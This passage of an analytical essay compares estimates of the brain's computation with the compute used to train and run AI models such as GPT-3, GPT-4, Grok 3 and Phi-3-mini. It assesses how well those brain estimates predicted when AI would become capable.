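| Moravec, by volume | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | AlphaGo Zero |
| Carlsmith, top of middle range | 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 |
| CoAtNet-7, cost of running | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 |
| CoAtNet-7, cost of training | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | Grok 3 |
| Highest retina estimate | 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²⁸ | None known |

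Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took roughly 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Moravec's estimate poorly predicted when machines would become general, since the first system to exceed it could only play Go. The middle estimates, of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, did better, because a forecast based on them would have been about right for the training compute at which language models became broadly useful, around 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. But the functional estimates in this section run from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so almost any outcome would have matched one of them.

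Running these models took much less computation than the estimates suggested. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people talk, that is 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, well below Moravec's 10¹⁴. Phi-3-mini needs only about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the same speed, less than a tenth of even the lowest estimate for a brain. Neither model does everything a brain does, and Phi-3-mini can't see or control a body. Even so, a machine can write, translate and pass exams with much less computation than the functional method assigns to a brain.

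A network can be trained with more compute than a brain is estimated to use and still not learn what a person learns. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, while an adult may have taken in around a billion from speech and reading. GPT-4 used more than four times as much training compute as the CoAtNet-7 estimate for running a brain for 18 years, but fell far short of an educated adult on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A longer training run of the same kind is unlikely to change that, because the parameters would still stop changing when the run ends.
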